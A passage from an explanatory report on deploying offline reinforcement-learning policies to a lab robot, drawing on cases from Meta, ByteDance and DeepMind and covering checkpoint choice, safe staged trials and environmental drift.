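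Meta did this with the rule that bids for advertisers in its auctions. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, used conservative Q-learning to tune the rule's couple of dozen parameters on a log of about 200,000 week-long campaigns. They couldn't tell offline which checkpoint was best, and they shared the slots for live A/B tests with many other teams. They therefore used a simulator to look for a training setting under which the choice of checkpoint mattered little. With the right penalty, every checkpoint after 400,000 training steps beat the existing rule by more than 0.5 per cent in the simulator. In the formula's terms, they made *t* small and the pool's average high, so they needed to test only one policy live. It beat the existing rule by 0.17 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.3) in a week-long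 test covering about 50 billion ad impressions.

ByteDance tested several policies in turn for deciding how large a bonus to offer a user for watching an advertisement. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company screened each new policy on held-out logs, using a scorer trained separately from the policies, and then ran live A/B tests. A version of IQL with a learned model of users earned 7.96 per cent more profit per user than an earlier type of offline policy. The scorer's ranking agreed with the live results. ByteDance's problem is easier to evaluate offline than the lab's, because a session has at most 6 to 20 offers, while a walk has 1,000 steps.

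Both companies avoided live fine-tuning because mistakes cost money immediately. Korenkevych and colleagues say that at some scales even a slightly worse bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours.

The closest match in robotics is the stacking experiment by Konyushkova and colleagues, which covers the plan up to choosing a policy and then adds a search over checkpoints. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies that cut energy use at two sites by about 9 and 13 per cent. Evaluation, learning from logged data and keeping within constraints were among the main difficulties. Healthcare is further behind. The two sepsis studies described earlier used hospital records and a simulator, so they can inform the offline ranking but not the trials.

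### When trials are dangerous

Step 2 is the riskiest part of the plan because it puts every candidate on the robot, including the worst. If a fall could break the robot or hurt someone, the lab should first drop the candidates that look riskiest offline. It should then start with the policy closest to the old controller and stop testing any candidate that fails once.

If this caution limits the lab to testing five of its 16 candidates, and safety is unrelated to quality, the best of the five is on average (1.77 − 1.16) × 15 ≈ 9 points worse than the best of the 16. That is more than all the trials after the first 80 could recover, so an intermediate stage that makes more candidates safe to test may be worth adding.

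*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for cooling data centres, proposes such stages. A policy goes from simulation to a small physical test rig, then to "shadow mode", in which it reads live sensors and computes actions while the existing controller stays in charge, and finally to supervised control of a non-critical part of the system. The stages after simulation are still plans. In shadow mode, the lab would see which torques a policy chooses in the states the old controller reaches, and would catch obvious faults such as a torque beyond the motor's limit. It would not see the states that the policy's own actions lead to, where most falls begin.

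Fine-tuning needs limits too. When Meta collected its log, it varied each bid at random by about 5 per cent and never by more than 50 per cent. This lowered performance by about 0.5 per cent, which Korenkevych and colleagues describe as close to the most they could accept. A lab with a fragile robot could also keep its exploration noise small, though it would learn more slowly.

### When the environment drifts

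A worn motor or a new floor makes old evidence less reliable, including the log. If this drift changes each candidate's value by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 20 points, FQE's error rises from 20 to 28 points, and its estimate is worth 1.1 trials instead of 2.25. The lab should therefore give the estimate less weight in step 3. It should also run the old controller in step 9 instead of relying on its logged average, because the drift affects that controller too.

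Trial results also go out of date. If a policy's value drifts by about 5 points a week, 20 trials from a month ago are about as informative as six run today. After a long fine-tuning run, the lab should therefore run new trials of the original policy before deciding whether to go back to it.

Drift favours fine-tuning, because the robot has changed somewhat since the candidates were trained. It also means that a single confirmation isn't enough. After launching its new bidding policy, Meta put the old rule back on part of the traffic for a week, and the new policy was still ahead by 0.16 per cent. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check at ByteDance, where switching back to plain IQL lowered profit per user by 6.56 per cent. The lab could do the same by holding back 20 trials from fine-tuning and running the old and new policies ten times each a month after the handover. With so few trials,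 the comparison has an error of about 13 points, so it would detect only a serious decline.
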